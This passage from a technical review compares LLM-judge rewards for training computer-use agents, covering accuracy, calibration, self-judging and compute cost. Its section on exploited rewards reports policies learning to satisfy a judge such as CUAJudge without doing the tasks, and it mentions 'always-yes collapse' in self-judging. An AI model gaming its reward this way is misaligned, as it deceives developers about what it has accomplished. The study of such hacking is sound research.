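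However, the environment must still be in the state the agent left it in, so this method doesn't work on stored runs whose environments no longer exist. The judge must also not change the result while checking it. According to Wan and colleagues, VAGEN's developers compared it as a reward only with other model-based rewards or with the untrained policy, so it isn't clear whether VAGEN can match a rule-based reward.

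### Why scores on different test sets don't compare

The same judge can score very differently from one test set to another. Wan and colleagues ran CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini on three of them:

| Test set | Source of the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | People | 62.6 |
| CUAStepBench | People | 68.5 |
| OmniGUIRewardBench | Rules | 83.8 |

The last score equals the F1 of 83.8 that UI-TARS-2 got on ByteDance's own test set. This match doesn't show that the two judges are equally good, because the same CUAJudge set-up scored 21 points lower on AgentRewardBench.

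The choice of runs explains part of the difference. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench from 278 runs with outcomes that their judge's teacher models had found unclear. An independent expert who judged these runs without seeing the labels reached an F1 of only 82.2. Li and colleagues' OmniGUIRewardBench has 1,409 runs that were not filtered this way, and about half of them are successes. ByteDance's set may also have a different share of successes.

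The test sets also define success differently. In OSReward, a run fails if the agent answers correctly from memory instead of finding the answer on the website. Rosset and colleagues count a run as successful if it meets the user's main purpose, so they would normally accept a restaurant booking made through a different service from the one the user named. A judge that applies one standard perfectly would therefore make errors under the other.

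Rule-based labels also contain mistakes. A judge based on GPT-5.5 disagreed with the rules on 71 of about 1,000 runs from OmniGUIRewardBench. A person who checked those 71 runs without knowing which verdicts were the judge's agreed with the judge on 48. XLANG, the group that maintains OSWorld, has fixed more than 300 issues in the benchmark, including changed web pages, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. To compare UI-TARS-2's judge with the others, someone would have to test it on the same runs with the same labels.

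### How SeekJudge turns a run into a reward

Wan and colleagues took the further step of training policies with their judge. SeekJudge separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it, and has four roles:

- *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes what changed.
- *Ground* looks at where the agent clicked and names the button or field at those coordinates.
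- *Seek* reads the resulting text timeline, decides which screenshot to examine and asks a question about it. It can repeat this for up to eight rounds before it gives its assessment.
- *Analyze* answers each question from that one screenshot.

No role handles more than two screenshots at a time. Ground also identifies what the agent clicked, whereas the record that UI-TARS-2's judge received might show a click only as a pair of coordinates. In the newsletter example, Ground would write that the agent clicked the newsletter box, and Seek could ask whether a later page shows that the setting was saved.

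A single 9-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge-9B, plays all four roles. Wan and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the outputs of larger models that had played the same roles on 10,905 tasks. It rates each run on seven scales, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model converts the ratings into a score for the whole run. SeekJudge also puts each step in one of nine classes, worth between −0.15 and +0.15. The reward is then

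reward = run score + (2/N) × sum of the step scores

where N is the number of steps. Suppose a run of ten steps has a run score of 0.70. Two steps complete parts of the task (+0.15 each), one is a harmful mistake (−0.15) and the rest are neutral. The step scores add up to 0.15, so the reward is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.73.

### SeekJudge against rule-based rewards

Wan and colleagues trained two policies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with each of four rewards. They used three domains of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system. Each domain had its own policy, with 12 to 24 tasks for training and 12 to 23 others for testing. OSWorld's rules decided whether a test run succeeded, whatever reward the policy had trained with. The table gives the average success rate on the test tasks:

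| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge did best with both policies. It beat the rules by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15 points, so run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to explain the lead. But the lead was 5.1 points with UI-TARS and only 1.5 points with Qwen, and the same variation implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for a single policy. SeekJudge therefore seems to have beaten the rules with UI-TARS and roughly matched them with Qwen.

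Even this result is less certain than the standard error suggests. Wan and colleagues estimated the run-to-run variation from only three pairs of repeated runs. The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of test tasks, which are so few that a different selection could change the result. Each success rate is an average over five checkpoints from across training, which favours a reward that works quickly, although SeekJudge was ahead at all five.

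Overfitting is one possible reason why training with a judge could beat training with the rules, even though the same rules scored the tests. Policies trained with rule-based rewards did best on the training tasks (56.2% for Qwen, against 48.9% with SeekJudge), but less of that success carried over to the test tasks. SeekJudge's graded rewards may also help, because when all eight attempts at a task fail, it can still give the highest reward to the one that got furthest.

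Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation with UI-TARS in Impress. The policy reached 30.4% with the rules and 35.9% when SeekJudge gave only pass or fail. It reached 33.6% with a graded score and 38.8% when step scores were added. Graded scores can't be the whole explanation, because the pass-or-fail version also did better than the rules. But a difference between two runs in one domain has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the order of the SeekJudge versions could easily be chance.

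Wan and colleagues also calibrated SeekJudge on labels from OSWorld's rules, which they were comparing it with. They used about 1,000 rule-labelled runs of the untrained policy to fit the statistical model that produces SeekJudge's run score. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such calibration. When the researchers replaced SeekJudge's statistical model in one setting with one fitted on the three judge test sets, UI-TARS still reached 36.5% in Impress, compared with 30.4% when trained with the rules. This suggests that SeekJudge's lead doesn't depend on the original calibration. But one of those test sets, OmniGUIRewardBench, includes OSWorld runs with rule-based labels, so the replacement wasn't entirely independent of the rules either.

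A developer with no rules would need labels from another source for this step, perhaps a few hundred human verdicts. Some developers who can write rules still prefer them to a judge. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a much larger agent whose reward comes from programs that inspect the computer's final state.

### Which rewards the policy exploited

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded both the judge's verdict and the rules' verdict on every run. The table shows how far each pass rate rose over 75 training steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points:

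| Reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

With CUAJudge, the rules confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement. Some of the rest may have been valid work that the rules wrongly rejected, but the 25-point difference most likely means the policy had learned to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks.

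OS-Themis allowed the least reward hacking, but the policy improved no more with it than with CUAJudge. At the start of training, OS-Themis's pass rate was already 16.9 points below the rule-based rate, so it was probably rejecting many real successes. A strict judge can prevent hacking and still leave the policy with too little to learn from, as Yue and Vance found with factual questions.

### Whether any policy judged itself

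Wan and colleagues don't name the models behind OS-Themis and CUAJudge in their training experiments. In their accuracy tests, OS-Themis ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, while CUAJudge ran on Qwen3-VL-8B in one version and GPT-5-mini in another. If either judge ran on Qwen3-VL-8B while training Qwen3-VL-8B, that run would directly test self-judging with a frozen copy.

These results are only weak evidence that a judge is easier to exploit when it shares the policy's model. The gaps fit that explanation if OS-Themis also used Qwen3-VL-8B in training. With OS-Themis as the judge, the Qwen policy finished 4.5 points behind the same policy trained with rule-based rewards, while the UI-TARS policy finished only 0.4 points behind. But CUAJudge shows a similar pattern, and if it used GPT-5-mini, shared weights can't explain its gaps. The Qwen policy may have gained more from the rules. OS-Themis's unconfirmed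 acceptances also rose only slightly, which counts against the idea that the Qwen policy had found weaknesses it shared with the judge.

Wan and colleagues could settle much of this by naming the models. A better experiment would train Qwen3-VL-8B twice, once with a frozen copy of the policy in SeekJudge's four roles and once with SeekJudge-9B in them. In these roles, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scores an F1 of 71.3 on CUAStepBench, compared with 74.2 for SeekJudge-9B. The gap is much larger on AgentRewardBench, at 61.2 against 76.6. On both test sets, the untrained model had high recall and low precision, so it accepted too many failures.

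### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A developer can also keep an imperfect judge and adjust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) did this with Qwen2-VL-7B as the judge and PPO as the training algorithm. The judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, so the agent's written output couldn't influence its verdict, but it also couldn't check anything the screenshot didn't show.

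The researchers first measured the judge's TPR and FPR on a separate set of tasks with human labels. They then replaced each verdict, 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The first section's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.25, so an accepted run gets a reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.65 ≈ 1.15 and a rejected run gets −0.25 / 0.65 ≈ −0.38. On average, a real success then gets 0.90 × 1.15 − 0.10 × 0.38 ≈ 1 and a failure gets 0.25 × 1.15 − 0.75 × 0.38 ≈ 0, the same as with a perfect judge.

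Success rates rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena and from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld. Sumyk and Kosovan report that corrected rewards did 5.1 points better on average than the judge's raw verdicts.

It isn't obvious why the correction helped so much. With fixed error rates, it subtracts the same number from every reward and divides the result by another. GRPO would cancel both changes, as it cancels a shared bonus. In PPO, the subtraction stops mattering once the value function adapts, but the division makes the advantages about 1.5 times larger in this example. Some of the gain could come from larger updates, from the subtraction's effect before the value function adapts, or from ordinary variation between runs. Training with raw rewards and a higher learning rate would help test the first explanation.

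The correction also assumes random errors. It doesn't remove the reward for a mistake the judge consistently misses, such as leaving the newsletter setting unsaved. If the policy learns to exploit this, the FPR rises above the value in the formula. CUAJudge's pass rate went from 7.4 points below the rules' rate to 17.7 points above it in 75 steps, so a correction based on its initial error rates would soon have been badly out of date.

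## What a verdict costs in compute and time

Self-judging removes the need for a separate judge model, but verdicts still take other resources. The judge needs compute to process the record of the run and memory to hold its weights. Training may have to wait for the verdicts. If the judge runs on an outside service, the provider charges for every call. Many judges also need training on labelled runs before they are accurate enough to use.

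How much of this a developer saves depends on whether the policy judges with its live weights or a frozen copy does the judging:

| Cost | Live policy | Frozen copy | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | Same as the policy | Same as the policy | Depends on the judge's size |
| Memory | No second model | A second model as large as the policy | Depends on the judge's size |
| Waiting | Judging competes with the policy for hardware | Judging can run alongside | Judging can run alongside |
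| Outside fees | None | None | None, unless the judge is behind a paid API |
| Labels | Necessary if the developer trains the model to judge | Same | Same, unless a trained judge already exists |

Using the policy as its own judge mainly reduces the hardware needed. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which trains a model on rubric scores, one worker node runs the judge while seven do the training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the policy's live weights for judging, which removes the separate reward model and the calls to it. The judge may then become more lenient, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse". Judging with a frozen copy of the policy avoids this but again requires memory for a second model.

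Any judge that runs on the developer's own machines avoids an outside provider's fees and delays, so these savings aren't specific to self-judging. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), scoring took up a substantial share of training time, partly because of API latency and a limit on simultaneous calls. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions for 500 steps took 25 hours with fixed rubrics. Two methods that keep revising the rubrics would have taken an estimated 51 and 60 hours. But the faster of these had already beaten the fixed rubrics' final score by step 250, after 22.5 hours, which is less time than the full fixed-rubric run took, even with the additional judging.

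Self-judging doesn't remove the need for labels. ByteDance still annotated data to teach UI-TARS-2 to judge.

### A worked estimate

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for every token it processes. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, so it needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

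These token counts are assumptions, not ByteDance's figures. Suppose a run has 30 steps, and each step adds a 1,200-token screenshot and 300 tokens of reasoning and commands. The policy processes 45,000 tokens. The judge reads all the text (9,000 tokens) and the last five screenshots (6,000). Its instructions and written verdict take another 500 tokens each, so the judge processes 16,000 in total.

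run: 45,000 × 4.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations

verdict: 16,000 × 4.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

One verdict adds about 36% to the run's compute. Sampling five verdicts and taking the majority adds about 180%.

A separate judge with 9 billion parameters needs 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, about 40% as many as a policy as large as UI-TARS-2 needs to judge itself. One verdict from the separate judge adds 14% to the run's arithmetic, and five add 70%. Self-judging can take less arithmetic than a separate judge when the policy is small. Wang and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter judge to score a 4-billion-parameter policy, and self-judging would have needed about 15% as much arithmetic per token.

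All 230 billion of UI-TARS-2's parameters must be held in memory, even though each token uses only some of them. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy would take up 460 gigabytes, compared with 18 for the 9-billion-parameter judge. The live policy can act as judge without a second set of weights, so a developer with a large policy gets this memory saving only by letting the judge change during training.

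These percentages also overstate how much judging adds to total training compute, because they leave out the update. Updating a model on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing it. With the update included, the run takes as much compute as processing 180,000 tokens, so one verdict by the policy adds about 9% and one by the smaller judge adds 3.5%. Using a value function, as PPO does, would reduce both percentages further.

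The estimate also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the context gets longer, so leaving it out probably understates the compute for the run more than for the verdict.

The estimate also makes the simplifying assumption that the policy processes each token only once. Models normally store their calculations for earlier text and reuse them, but this works only if nothing earlier in the input has changed. ByteDance gives the agent its most recent steps in full and summaries of the older ones. Each time an old step drops out, the model may have to process much of the remaining context again. The policy could then process well over 45,000 tokens in a run, and judging would be a smaller share of the total.

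The amount of arithmetic a verdict requires is also a poor guide to how long it takes, because a model can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Providers therefore charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. Wan and colleagues cite prices of $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written for an open model of about 9 billion parameters. For GPT-5-mini, the prices are $0.25 and $2.00. At these prices, 100,000 of the verdicts in the example would cost about $70 with the open model and $490 with GPT-5-mini. Either sum is small for a company that trains large models, so waiting time may matter more than fees.

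### Cheaper verdicts and their risks

Cutting the screenshots from five to two would save 3,600 tokens in the example, a little over a fifth of the verdict's tokens, but the decisive screenshot might be among those removed. Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots can also mislead a judge, even when the decisive one is included. The choice of screenshots may therefore matter more than their number. Choosing well also takes compute and time, since something has to examine the whole run first.

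A developer can also skip the written verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to find out whether a Qwen3 model thinks an answer meets a criterion. The model can write its verdict. The researchers can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". Or they can train a *probe*, a small linear classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal state without changing the model. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers, as an F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts:

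| Judge's size | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probes had the advantage of training on about 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts. But fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the F1 of its written verdicts only to 0.708. A small model's internal state apparently contains information about the answer that is missing from its written verdict.

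The probe also worked as a training reward. With the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as judge, a policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The two judges differ in size and training as well as method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the written verdict.

If the judge were the live policy, a probe would probably need regular refitting, because each update changes the internal state the probe reads. A judge that writes nothing also can't use Zhou's remedy of answering first, because that requires room to reason. But Raychev and colleagues got better stories from judges that didn't reason, so more writing doesn't always produce a better reward.

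*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called E-GRM. The judge first gives several short answers in parallel. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns the majority answer. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark samples passed the agreement test. If a reasoned verdict takes 1,000 output tokens and five short answers take 50 in total, the average falls from 1,000 output tokens per verdict to 470.

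This method's weakness is that verdicts can agree and still be wrong. A judge that is confidently wrong about unsaved settings will give the same wrong verdict five times and skip the reasoning that might have corrected it. Because the verdicts are yes or no, even a judge that guesses at random will give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases. The saving is also smaller for an agent's judge, because it has to read the long record whether or not it then reasons.

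Live self-judging can reduce compute further, because the policy has already processed its own attempt and can reuse the stored calculations. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute a score from the policy's prediction at the last token of its answer. The score is the difference between the log-probability of a token chosen in advance and a constant, multiplied by a coefficient. To compute it, the model processes only one additional token, compared with 16,000 for the verdict in the example.

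However, the researchers train this score to match a verifier's rewards, so the method still needs an independent source of rewards and tasks with checkable answers. For an agent, reusing the stored calculations would also give the judge exactly the input that the policy had, so the developer couldn't withhold the policy's own reasoning and claims of success.

### Judging while the environment is busy

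Wan and colleagues reduce the wait for a verdict by starting SeekJudge before the run ends. After an agent clicks, the website or program takes time to respond, and the policy's processors have nothing to do for that run. The reward server uses these gaps as follows:

1. The training program sends each screenshot and action to the server as soon as it has them. They can arrive in any order.
2. The server sorts them into the right sequence, so the training program doesn't have to keep track of the judging.
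3. While the environment carries out later actions, Condense and Ground process the earlier steps.
4. When the run ends, Seek reads the finished text timeline and scores the run, with Analyze's help if it needs more evidence.
5. The server returns the scores to the training program.

Only the fourth step has to wait for the end of the run. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B with and without this overlap and measured the average time per round of interaction. In the table, "overhead" is the time that neither the policy nor the environment spent on its own work, most of which was waiting for the judge. All times are in seconds:

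| Domain | Total, judging afterwards | Total, with overlap | Overhead, judging afterwards | Overhead, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 61.0 | 46.6 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
| Impress | 55.3 | 48.0 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Operating system | 59.2 | 51.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 48.8 | 18.3 | 7.9 |

Overlap cut the overhead by more than half and the total time by about 17%. It changes when the judge runs but not its input, so it shouldn't make the verdicts less accurate.

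A self-judge could use the same gaps if it can divide its work this way. UI-TARS-2's judge could process the text as it arrived, but it would have to wait until the run ended to identify the last five screenshots. The gaps may also be smaller in a system that runs many attempts at once, because the policy can work on one attempt while it waits for another.

SeekJudge also needs less context than other judges because no request contains more than two screenshots. For a run with 52 screenshots, its largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. If request sizes follow the same trends in longer runs, CUAJudge would fill a context window of 128,000 tokens at about 90 screenshots, OS-Themis at about 160 and SeekJudge at about 700. The SeekJudge figure is only a rough estimate because it is far beyond the measured range.

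On 43 runs that all the judges assessed, SeekJudge was also the cheapest at every length, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 cost about a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues calculated costs from token prices rather than measured processor time, so that a judge wouldn't seem expensive merely because its software handles requests one by one. They also treated repeated text as free, so for Seek they counted only the cost of reading the longest request in each case, plus the cost of everything it wrote. Logs from their server support this rule, but a developer whose server discards stored calculations sooner would pay more.

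The figures per verdict don't include making the judge. Fine-tuning SeekJudge-9B took about 41 hours on eight GPUs (328 GPU-hours), after larger models had produced the training examples. Each policy then trained for roughly a day on eight faster GPUs (about 190 GPU-hours), so fine-tuning the judge took more GPU-hours than training a single policy. The main experiment trained six policies with SeekJudge, so fine-tuning it added just under 30% to their combined GPU-hours. SeekJudge needed little human labelling, since people scored only about 20 runs in detail to set the criteria.

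### One small model as environment and judge

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system that trains agents to call software tools such as a weather service. A single freely downloadable model, Qwen3-8B, writes the tasks, plays the user, simulates the tools' responses and judges the run. It gives a reward of 1 if the run meets all the criteria, 0 if it meets most of them and −1 if it fails badly. The tasks become harder and the criteria stricter as the agent improves.

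Tang and colleagues used a frozen Qwen3-8B to judge three agents during training, and whether this counts as self-judging depends on the agent. One agent also started as Qwen3-8B, so its judge was a copy of its starting weights. The other two started as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which are from the same family as the judge but have different weights.

The judge also has information the agent lacks, including the user's real goal and the tools the task should require. This lets a frozen copy with the same knowledge as the policy catch mistakes that the policy couldn't have recognised. On 410 tool-use records with mostly known results, the judge's accuracy was 0.87, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.93. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. Many of the failures were correct tool calls that the researchers had altered, and these may be easier to detect than a trained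 policy's mistakes.

The self-judged agent improved on all six parts of two benchmarks. Its largest gain was on tasks with several turns, from 39.9% to 46.4%. Even there, the 95% intervals before and after training overlap, so the evidence of improvement is modest. Qwen3-8B-Base gained far more on simple tool calls, rising from 8.4% to 83.9%, but it could barely use the tools at the start.

TRUSTEE uses four of its eight processors to run the simulator, and those four sit idle during policy updates, so it doesn't save the memory a second model would need. The self-judged agent still finished training in 30 hours. On the same eight processors, EnvScaler, which builds its environments as code, took 170 hours, and two methods that train on existing data took 20 and 21 hours.

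A training run used on the order of 100 million simulator tokens, or about 4,000 for each of the 25,600 attempts. These cover the simulated user and tools as well as the verdict. If all of these were output tokens, they would cost about $20 at the open-model rate that Wan and colleagues cite and $200 with GPT-5-mini, excluding any charge for input.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the simulator with a much larger Qwen model, which has 397 billion parameters and needed eight additional processors. With it, the Qwen3-8B agent scored 41.3% on tasks with several turns, lower than with its own frozen copy. The larger model did better in only two of the nine comparisons across the three agents. This is some evidence that a small model can be good enough. But the larger model also wrote the tasks and simulated the tools, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of its verdicts were better.

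### Comparisons at equal compute

No published comparison of self-judging with a separate judge seems to give both the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues compared a 9-billion-parameter checker with a separate one three times as large, and Tang and colleagues doubled the number of processors for their larger simulator.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on this cost in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B on medical questions from HealthBench, using criteria written by physicians. In the baseline, a frozen Qwen3-32B judged the answers on as many processors as the policy used for training. Each step had 32 questions with four answers each and an average of 11 criteria, so the judge gave about 1,400 verdicts per step. Scoring took 70% to 80% of the training time.

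They then had the live policy judge its own answers. This shortened each step by up to 30% "when using the same number of GPUs". It isn't clear whether that number includes the GPUs that served the baseline's judge. If it doesn't, self-judging also used half as many GPUs, and the GPU time per step fell by up to 65%.

The policy's answers improved too. On the hardest HealthBench questions, GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147 before training, 0.446 after training with the frozen judge, and 0.486 or 0.500 after training with the live one, depending on a sampling setting. Ye and colleagues suggest that the judging improved along with the answers. There is no sign that the live judge's leniency ruined training here, although the original Qwen3-32B had given its own answers 0.288, nearly twice the 0.147 from GPT-4.1. The physicians' detailed criteria may have helped by leaving the judge less to decide. As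 the answers became more complete, however, they also became longer and less clear.

Both arrangements are forms of self-judging, because the baseline's judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. The study therefore compares judging with the policy's current weights to judging with its starting weights, and can't show whether using a different model as the judge would have been a better use of compute. It also doesn't hold total compute equal between the two arrangements.

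A proper test would give both arrangements the same total compute and let the one whose verdicts use less of it train on more attempts. In the worked example, with one verdict per run and the compute for updates included, the 9-billion-parameter judge would allow only about 5% more attempts than self-judging, and even a small difference in accuracy could outweigh that. With five verdicts per run, it would allow about 23% more, so the compute it saves could matter much more.
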